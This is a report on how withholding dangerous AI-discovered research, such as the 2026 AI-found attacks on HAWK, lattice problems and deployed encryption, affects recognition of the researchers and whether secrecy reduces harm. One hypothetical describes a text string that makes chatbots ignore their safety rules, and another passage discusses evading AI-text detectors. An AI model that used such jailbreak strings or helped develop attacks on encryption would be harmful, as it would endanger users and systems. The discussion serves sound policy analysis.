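# Withholding dangerous AI research, and how secrecy affects recognition of the people who did it

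## How do researchers earn credit, and what does secrecy take away?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes find things that other people could use to do harm, such as a way to break an encryption scheme or a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Some of these findings never reach the public, and others reach it late or in part. A government may forbid publication, a company may keep the work internal, or the researchers may choose to stay silent. Withholding means keeping back all or part of a result, whoever makes the decision and whatever the reason. Governments have long withheld work on nuclear weapons and code-breaking on similar grounds.

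Withholding dangerous research may protect the public, but it also disadvantages the people who did the work. Scientists and engineers build their reputations largely on work that others can read, test and use. Someone whose best result is secret has little to show a hiring committee or a prize jury. How much they lose depends on how researchers earn credit for open work.

### Owning a discovery by giving it away

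The classic account of scientific credit comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he argued that scientists who publish a law of nature give up control over it, because anyone may then use it without permission or payment. Unlike a carpenter, who can keep or sell a chair, they keep only the recognition for their discovery. That is why scientists care so much about priority, meaning recognition as the first to make a discovery. Merton regarded the famous quarrels over priority, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus, as a normal product of this arrangement.

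Recognition depends on publication. The sociologist Robert K. Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the discoverer has no ulterior motive. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, did not share important discoveries with other scientists, and Merton cited Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Merton made no exception for dangerous knowledge, though he added in a later footnote that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work.

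Merton returned to the subject in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), where he described the seeming paradox that scientists make a finding their own by giving its substance away. He traced this exchange to Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the seventeenth century, when many investigators still kept their results to themselves. Oldenburg guaranteed them credit as discoverers if they disclosed their results openly. Each citation gives a little of that credit, because it directs readers to the source and records that the later author owes something to the earlier one.

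Honors that rank above citation include medals, named chairs, election to learned societies, the Nobel Prize and, for a very few researchers, a law or constant named after them. Merton held that the other outward rewards of science, including income, promotion and access to staff and equipment, all derive from recognition by peers. Recognition also gives researchers bargaining power. If rival employers have read a researcher's work, she can get an outside offer and use it to ask for better terms. Other employers can't judge the value of work that only her present employer knows about.

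Credit also builds on earlier credit. Merton's "Matthew effect" is the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more recognition than unknown ones for comparable work. His example was two papers that R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back, taking turns as first author. Other scientists cited one about 310 times and the other about 525 times. The more cited paper listed Lewontin first, and he was already well known among the geneticists who read both. If recognition builds on itself, a researcher who keeps an early result secret loses the citations to it and also some of the recognition it would have brought to later work.

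Engineers have other ways to earn recognition. Anyone who uses a working system can see its maker's skill. A patent names the inventor and grants an exclusive right for a limited time. Colleagues who watched someone solve a hard problem can tell that person's next employer. Merton saw a conflict between common ownership in science and private ownership in technology, and he cited an American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether. Secrecy weakens these forms of recognition to different degrees. The public may use a product without learning who solved the problem inside it. An ordinary patent requires the inventor to describe the invention publicly. Colleagues can praise only the work they are free to discuss. AI researchers depend on both scientific and engineering recognition, since they write papers and also build models that people use.

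### What coming second costs

A researcher who keeps a finding secret risks someone else making the same discovery and publishing it. Independent discoveries are common, and Merton put the number of them in the thousands. *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), a commentary on his work, reports his explanation that a solution becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem.

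The economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effects of losing such a race in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before the paper appears. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein looked for pairs of teams that had solved the same or a very similar protein, where the slower team had made its deposit before the faster team's structure became public. This meant that neither team could have copied the other's finished structure. The team whose structure came out second was, in scientists' slang, "scooped". Because the archive eventually releases every deposit, Hill and Stein could also see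 projects that never became papers.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The winners came somewhat more often from North America, Europe and top-50 universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates.

| Outcome | Winning projects | Losing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Published as a paper | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
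| Appeared in a top-10 journal | 32% | about 6 points lower |
| Citations in five years | about 29 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

In Hill and Stein's data, the winning paper in a scientific race received 56 percent of the pair's citations and the losing paper 44 percent, a more even split than in the winner-take-all contests economists had often used to model such races. Most of the loss arose because losing papers appeared in less prominent journals. When both papers reached ranked journals, the loser received about 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Editors of leading journals seldom accepted a paper if its result had already appeared elsewhere before submission.

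Researchers who start first can still receive less recognition, as happened in a race to determine the structure of a protein complex. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. By the spring of 2013 Irvine had pulled ahead and deposited its structure a week before Leiden did. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

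The effects also reached later work. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers. The gap was 34 percent for those who had published for seven years or less and 16 percent for veterans. Reputation could matter more than publishing first, since a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-regarded one received only 46 percent of the pair's citations. A well-regarded laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65 percent.

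Scientists expect far worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, about 9 percent of those they approached, and the average respondent predicted 59 percent fewer citations for a scooped paper. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school. This fear could make researchers resist a request to hold back a paper even when the likely loss is modest.

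However, the modest figures apply to short delays. Losing papers that came out within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost roughly half. Hill and Stein caution that teams partly choose how long to wait, so the delay may not cause the whole difference. Still, a classified result can stay secret for decades, leaving its author with no paper during that time, whereas about 85 percent of the losing projects in the study still became papers. For long secrecy, the 21 percent figure is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

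Researchers who keep a discovery secret may also lose more than credit for that one discovery. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) found that the earliest papers in some fields receive so many citations that an author who wants to be cited does better to write the first paper than the best one. Other fields showed no such advantage. Where it exists, a researcher who starts a field in secret loses the advantage to whoever first publishes in it.

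### Five things that can stay secret

Secrecy is rarely total. It can cover almost any combination of a result's existence, its content, the method behind it, the date of the discovery and the discoverer's name. Suppose that in March Hanna, a researcher at a chatbot company, uses a new search method she invented to find a short string of text that makes any chatbot ignore its safety rules.

If the company hides that the result exists, Hanna has an unexplained gap in her record, and nobody outside knows to ask about it. If the company announces the discovery but withholds the string, people hear of an achievement they cannot check or build on, and their opinion of Hanna depends on how far they trust her employer. Once engineers have repaired the chatbots, the company might publish the string but keep the search method secret. Hanna then gets credit for a find that could have been luck, but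 none for the method, which may be the better work because others could have applied it to many problems.

When a university group publishes the same string in June, Hanna needs a record from March that outsiders trust. Without one, she cannot show that she was first or that she did not copy. Hill and Stein describe an argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David that first place counts for so much partly because a team that publishes second cannot prove it would have succeeded without the first team's paper. The company could also publish everything except Hanna's name. Readers would then credit the company or the best-known person in her department.

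Some of these facts are more dangerous than others. An attacker could use the string immediately and might use the search method on other systems. Knowing only that such a string exists would help an attacker less, although it suggests that a search would be worth the effort. Hanna's name and the date would be of little use to an attacker who already knew the string existed.

### Who keeps the secret

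The losses also depend on who imposes the secrecy, because that determines who may still read the work and who can release it. When a government classifies information, it restricts access to people it has individually authorised by granting them a security clearance. A researcher whose result is classified may still have many cleared expert readers, but she cannot publish it on her own authority and may face legal punishment if she tries.

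Company confidentiality rests mainly on employment contracts and on the employer's ownership of the work. The company can lift it at any time. Its reasons may be commercial, protective or both, and outsiders often cannot tell which. A researcher who withholds work voluntarily, as Cavendish did, can reverse the decision or tell only the engineers who can fix a weakness. She may also have the weakest evidence afterwards, because there may be no agency or employer records to support her claim. A result can fall under more than one of these arrangements, for example when a company does classified work for a government.

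### Some terms from cryptography

Several disputes over withheld results concern cryptography (the design of codes and related schemes) and cryptanalysis (the study of how to break them). With older ciphers, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement by giving each person a pair of linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Similar key pairs are used for digital signatures, which the owner makes with the private key and anyone can check with the public one.

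The link between the keys relies on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as the public knows, impractical to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but ordinary computers can't recover the primes from the product when the numbers are large enough. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which calculates using the quantum states of matter or light, could do it easily. Post-quantum cryptography is the attempt to replace the vulnerable schemes with ones that run on ordinary computers and should withstand quantum computers too.

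Many of the replacements use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* covers two lattice-based standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ML-KEM helps two parties set up a shared key, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, so confidence in a scheme grows as cryptanalysts attack it and fail. A successful attack is therefore a scientific contribution, but it also endangers everyone who still uses the scheme.

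AI has made such attacks a current concern. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an unreleased model's theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards. MeriTalk reported that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged the attack to fall far short of breaking either standard as used today. Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

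## What was withheld when AI found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

The lattice attack that Anthropic published in full, with proofs, on November 30, 2026, was separate from the discoveries that led to the US government's warning two days later. Those discoveries concern encryption that people use every day, and almost everything about them is still secret. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies did not name the algorithms or the researchers.

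Anthropic had already published an AI-found attack in July, on a scheme that nobody had put into use.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition for additional signature standards. It was the only candidate built on lattices.

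To forge HAWK signatures, an attacker needs the private key, and finding it means working out a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown how to reduce this problem to a lattice with about half as many dimensions. Their method needed an extra symmetry, a way to move the lattice's points around that leaves the lattice unchanged, and they said at the time that the method did not affect HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, then found the missing symmetry.

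Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model searched for weaknesses by reading published papers, running computations and exchanging messages. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. The employee who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organizing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

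For HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a target for attackers, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing it.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it, with demonstration code, on July 28. This was responsible disclosure, the practice of telling those who can repair a weakness before telling the public. The US government and some companies also received advance copies. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on July 29.

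Because the attack is public, other researchers can see how it draws on van Gent and Pulles's work and cite them. They can also compare it with rival work. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach.

In July, Anthropic withheld some results, mainly because it had not finished checking them. Its announcement described an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, shortened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier method. The model devised it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic mentioned further attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers and promised details later. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw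 in a system that people already relied on.

### The request to pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks began in the summer between the Trump administration and several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

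Reports differ on what the pause involved and who followed it. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, with a plan to confine the work to small, defined teams in close contact with the agency.

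Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop asking its models cryptography questions and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes this to an internal message that The Information had seen and OpenAI had not confirmed. OpenAI did not stop all of its cryptography work.

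VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had paused. AFP took the December 5 joint statement as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI were still running tests. The evidence for that reading is thin, because AFP relied on a remark about slowing research that the companies had attributed to an outside cryptographer. However, the companies also wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

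Reports of a pause and reports of a restriction may be compatible, because either word could fairly describe a lab that stops most of its staff from working on encryption while a small team continues. Researchers on that team may make discoveries they can't publish, while the others lose the chance to make them.

### The lattice papers

On November 16, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of results about structured and unstructured lattices. The recipients included future members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel of 21 cryptographers who later assessed the work. Structured lattices have a regular algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit. The two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use them. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern, so schemes built on them are slower but may give an attacker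 less to exploit.

The main paper presents an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The running time of an exponential method multiplies every time *n*, the size of the problem, grows by a fixed amount, so a modest increase in key size can make an attack impractical. The running time of a polynomial method grows much more slowly, as a fixed power of *n* such as *n*³. A quasi-polynomial method falls between them. Its running time is *n* raised to a power that grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, so it is faster than any exponential method once *n* is large enough.

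The sizes in use are far from that point. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that both standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding structured blocks. Adding blocks also raises the exponent in the formula for how much computation the new algorithm needs.

A simplified calculation shows how much the exponent matters. The base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, and 256⁸ equals 2⁶⁴, the same number of steps as the old estimate for HAWK-256. With an exponent 16 times as large, the number of steps becomes 256¹²⁸, or 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the standards.

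The reviewers expected the attack to improve soon but did not know whether improvements would make real keys easier to break. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Anthropic credited all four papers to unreleased Claude models that it was using internally, and its announcement named no human discoverer. MeriTalk and Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* also credit a research version of Claude and name no person. Root.cz adds that Anthropic published the main claims in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Readers can therefore verify the mathematics without learning who at Anthropic chose the problem, guided the model or checked its output.

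Anthropic's July announcement also referred to the person behind the HAWK attack only as a researcher at the company. The methods are public, so secrecy does not explain the missing names. When a model does most of the work, an employee's contribution may go unrecognized even in open research.

### Two weeks of rumor

Two weeks passed between the private drafts and publication. Based on Hill and Stein's results, a delay this short should reduce an author's recognition only slightly, but it left time for rumors.

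On November 25, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI labs almost certainly had major cryptographic discoveries they had not published, and he predicted that some would break systems in use. Two days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he described a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, November 29, the Anthropic security engineer Steve Weis posted a link to CIRG's new website. Many readers thought this meant an announcement was imminent, but Weis replied that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything.

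Then the title of the main paper leaked. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the work, posted a hash of the title. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but impractical to turn back into it. People sometimes publish one to prove later what they knew on a given date. But anyone who guesses the text can check the guess by computing its hash. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title to prevent this, and someone recovered it by the next morning.

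The 21 cryptographers had gone public as a group only that weekend. Members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, all taking part as individuals. They formed the group to advise on how to disclose a broken scheme and warn the people affected. The group had not yet issued a statement when Weis linked to its website, so readers had to guess why it existed.

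Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, tried to calm the alarm on Monday by posting that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such assurances to "random folks like me", The Block reported. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, blamed everyone who had kept the paper secret for causing panic over a result that he thought needed no secrecy.

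Glazer's criticism relies partly on hindsight. Anthropic needed outside experts to confirm that the attack could not threaten real systems, and two weeks is a short time for that. Kobeissi's complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic could have said earlier that this paper endangered nobody.

A general promise that no one had found weaknesses in deployed encryption would have been false. The NSA had asked for a pause before the rumors began, and the Financial Times reported that a different discovery had prompted the request. Several commentators nevertheless concluded from the harmless lattice paper that the alarm was unfounded, and thezvi later pointed out that they were wrong.

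### The weaknesses that stayed secret

The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in its warning of December 2. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery behind the warning was "different from the theoretical threat" from earlier in the week, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. He also called the discovery new and valid, according to heise's summary of the Financial Times report.

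According to the joint statement of December 5, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in deployed encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
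| Algorithm affected | HAWK, a candidate signature scheme | Problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at sizes far above those in use | Not named |
| Method | Public, with demonstration code | Public, with proofs | Withheld |
| Date of discovery | Not given exactly; Anthropic told the designers in June | Not given exactly; Anthropic shared drafts on November 16 | Withheld, beyond "recent months" |
| Date made public | July 28 | November 30 | December 2, existence only |
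| Discoverers | Claude Mythos Preview and an employee whom the announcement did not name | Unreleased Claude models; the announcement named no person | Unnamed researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI |

Some information about the weaknesses is public anyway. The recommended fix is to replace older public-key schemes, which suggests that the weaknesses are among them. On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used scheme based on curves rather than on multiplying primes. An attacker choosing where to look would notice both facts, though neither proves which algorithm is weak, because quantum computers already gave companies a reason to abandon all of these schemes.

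A flaw in the mathematics also takes longer to repair than a programming error, because engineers can often fix faulty code with an update but must replace a flawed algorithm wherever it runs. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities aim to complete the wider change by early 2031.

Even that date might be too early to publish the methods. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption can't protect messages that have already been collected. The discoverers might therefore have to wait many years to publish a paper.

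### Who was first?

Without discovery dates, nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say which company was first. The companies also have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, each could have been first to discover its own.

The word "separately" in their statement is also hard to test. A team that hears a rival has broken a particular algorithm knows where to search, even if it never sees the method. Outsiders would need both teams' records to rule out such a hint.

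On July 28, Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and shortened AES as the strongest it had found so far. If that was accurate, the company probably found its weakness in deployed encryption after that date and before the rumors of late November. OpenAI has published nothing that suggests a similar earliest date.

Structural biologists can check such claims against the dated deposits in the Protein Data Bank. The closest equivalent here may be the companies' reports to the US government, which could show when each company told officials but not when its researchers made the discovery. Officials may also keep the reports secret for decades, as Britain did with its invention of public-key cryptography.

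The companies did not explain why they withheld the dates. One plausible reason is that a date would help a rival estimate which generation of model could make the discovery. Someone with a model of similar strength would then know that the search was worth trying. This would make the date more sensitive than the discovery date of an ordinary software bug, which helps an attacker very little.

The companies still get some recognition, because their joint statement tells customers and governments that both had models capable of finding the weaknesses and that both reported them. The researchers have no paper or date to point to, and the statement doesn't name them.

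### Theft or rediscovery?

American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. A stolen method could save an adversary months of research. On this view, the danger begins when a lab makes the discovery, even if it never publishes, which is a reason to stop the research as well as to keep the results secret.

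Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, disagrees with the second step. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argues that neither national borders nor a few AI labs can contain mathematics. If the labs stopped looking for weaknesses, adversaries could still find them while defenders learned nothing.

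Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article. Such products commonly use lattices, so her company benefits if customers remain confident in them after Anthropic's attack. This is a reason to treat her reassurances about lattices with care. Her case for continued research is less obviously self-serving, since more research could also expose flaws in her company's products.

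Researchers outside the American labs are already using AI to find attacks. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents produce large numbers of candidate attacks and exact tests eliminate almost all of them. The researchers, based in Britain and Poland, reported failures in eight published cryptographic constructions, including an electronic voting protocol that failed to hide how a coerced person had voted. They published in August, with evidence that others can reproduce.

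Their results support Goldwasser's claim about the spread of the skill, but they do not show that outsiders could match the secret findings. All eight failures came from how designers had used a mathematical assumption, and the assumption itself was not broken, whereas the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported are in the mathematics. The possibility of rediscovery also does not settle the concern about theft, because a thief who obtains a method today gains time even if someone else would have found it next year.

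Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement. They also tightened security and restricted access to the findings, and they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may slow criminals, but they could also stop an academic from rediscovering a weakness and publishing it under her own name.

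In November, Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, asked the labs to let academics use their strongest models, with enough computing time to test important schemes. He also wanted the labs to publish failed attacks, since a scheme that resists a serious attempt deserves more trust. CIRG likewise asked the labs to share what they had tried and how much effort they had spent.

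### Who could see the next discovery?

The NSA's role may grow. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared the arrangement to a secret system of regulation. Reuters reported the same day that researchers at the labs might get security clearances and that the NSA might see their findings first. The agency had quarreled with cryptographers over publication in the 1970s and 1980s, but most of those researchers worked in universities.

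One warning about such rules is that non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work once the government classified it. The United States grants security clearances almost entirely to its own citizens. A foreign researcher at an American lab might therefore find and report a weakness, then have no right to read the later analysis or join the team that continues it. An American colleague with a clearance could discuss the result with other cleared experts, who might vouch for her.

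The rules could also affect people outside the labs. In June, Anthropic was free to send its attack directly to HAWK's designers, several of whom work in the Netherlands. If the NSA had seen the attack first and the government had classified it, the designers might have kept defending a scheme that American officials already knew was weak.

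## When does holding back an AI result reduce harm?

Withholding a result reduces harm only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders. Keeping the HAWK attack from the scheme's designers would have protected nobody, because no one was using HAWK yet. Publishing a way to break encryption that people rely on is more dangerous, but keeping it secret also deprives defenders of details they need to repair the encryption.

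### How true information can cause harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this kind of danger, "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because the specifics themselves are dangerous. The thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb was an idea hazard, because a capable physicist could work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a dangerous possibility among facts that are already public, because a warning can save attackers from searching through their many options.

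If Hanna's company announced her chatbot attack without the string, it would remove the data hazard but still reveal the idea. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible can help others repeat it.

Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a rival who notices that a group of cryptographers has suddenly stopped publishing may guess that they have found something.

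Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the harm. Researchers can also avoid having a secret to guard by not looking for a dangerous result. He gave the example of a country that already has far better weapons than its enemies. If its designs leak after a few years, inventing the next weapon early may only mean that both sides have it sooner.

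He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. So the people who decide whether to withhold a result may gain status from secrecy that keeps its author from being recognized. This is a reason to have someone else check their estimate of the danger.

### Who gains more from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to estimate whether withholding a result reduces harm. Publication usually helps both attackers and defenders, so they asked what determines which side gains more.

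Attackers gain little from a published result if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from one another, as a state laboratory might. They also gain little if they cannot use it, which may be true of an amateur who does not understand the paper. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

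Each part of a release helps a different range of people. A new scientific insight helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Working code helps weaker programmers, since strong ones could write their own from the paper. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves. A lab that mainly fears petty criminals might therefore publish the idea and withhold the code and weights, but this would do less to stop a well-funded government.

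Defenders benefit from publication if it tells them something new, a remedy exists, and the remedy is practical for them to adopt. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several kinds of knowledge on these points.

| Knowledge | Available defense | Side that publication tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often ready within weeks and easy to distribute | Defenders, once the maker has had time to prepare the patch |
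| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, published in 2003 | New locks, which each building must install by hand | Attackers, at least until owners replace the locks |
| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Little or none | Attackers |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | None that is adequate, and a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker | Attackers |

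AI researchers had often borrowed arguments from software security, including the maxim that "security through obscurity" does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than code. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software patch can change.

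Software that detects AI-generated speech or text might help, but it has limits too. A company might have to monitor its staff's calls and put up with false alarms to catch the false executive. Attackers can also use a public detector to find fakes that it misses. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

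Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. They also considered only security, leaving out other benefits of publication such as economic growth and public oversight of the labs, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

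Their conclusion is about misuse of AI systems, so it does not necessarily apply to everything that AI discovers. Engineers can patch a programming error in the usual way even if a model found it, but the encryption weaknesses of 2026 are more like the master-key flaw.

### A worked example

The time needed for repairs can determine whether holding back a result reduces harm. In a simplified example with invented figures, researchers find a flaw in a widely used system and publish it at once. Attackers have a working method immediately, and defenders take 12 months to finish their repairs, so the period of exposure is 12 months.

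Now suppose the researchers withhold the method and publish only a warning. Defenders lack the details, so repairs take 18 months. Hostile rivals rediscover the method after *r* months, which leaves systems exposed for 18 − *r* months, or not at all if *r* is 18 or more. Publishing the method would leave them exposed for 12 months, so withholding shortens exposure only if *r* is greater than 6. For example, withholding cuts exposure to 8 months if rivals need ten months, but lengthens it to 15 if they need three.

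In general, withholding wins if rediscovery takes longer than the extra repair time that secrecy causes. Other figures give different thresholds.

| Situation | Repair time if published | Repair time if withheld | When withholding gives less exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 months | 18 months | Rediscovery takes more than 6 months |
| The warning includes most of what defenders need | 12 months | 13 months | Rediscovery takes more than 1 month |
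| Defenders must replace equipment everywhere | 48 months | 54 months | Rediscovery takes more than 6 months |
| Secrecy leaves defenders unaware of the flaw | 12 months | Never | Only if nobody hostile ever rediscovers it |
| No repair is possible | Never | Never | After any delay in rediscovery |

The equipment case has the same threshold as the original example, but withholding removes a smaller share of the exposure. If rediscovery takes 12 months, withholding cuts exposure by half in the original example, from 12 months to 6, but by only an eighth for the equipment, from 48 months to 42.

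Responsible disclosure can do better than either choice. If the researchers privately give the full method to everyone who must make repairs, the repairs take 12 months and exposure falls to 12 − *r* months. That is shorter than with immediate publication, however soon rivals succeed. But the defenders must be few enough to reach and able to keep the secret. This makes private disclosure more practical for HAWK, which had a small team of designers, than for encryption used by millions of organizations.

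The researchers would not know *r* in advance, and relying on its average can mislead them. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that rivals need one month and a 25 percent chance that they need 33. The average is nine months, which is above the threshold of six. But exposure would be 17 months in the first case and zero in the second, for an average of 12.75 months, which is slightly worse than publishing. The long wait in the second case cannot make up for the short one in the first, because delay after the repairs are complete does not reduce exposure any further.

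The example also assumes that every month of exposure is equally harmful. Publication gives the method to all capable attackers, while rediscovery may give it to only one. If that makes each month after rediscovery half as harmful as a month after publication, withholding is better even if a rival succeeds on the first day, because 18 months at half the harm equal only nine. But an attacker with a secret method can attack people who do not know what to look for. If that makes each month after rediscovery one and a half times as harmful, *r* must exceed 10 rather than 6 for withholding to be better.

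The calculation also leaves out theft, the encrypted messages that adversaries have already collected, the work other scientists could have built on the result, and the recognition its author loses.

The least certain figure is usually *r*, and the people who estimate it may have a stake in the answer. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to say that others are close behind, while officials who want secrecy have a reason to say the opposite. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected one common form of the argument, in which a group publishes a risky paper because another group soon will anyway. If every group reasons this way, the whole field publishes. They suggested that researchers ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

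### When several groups hold the same secret

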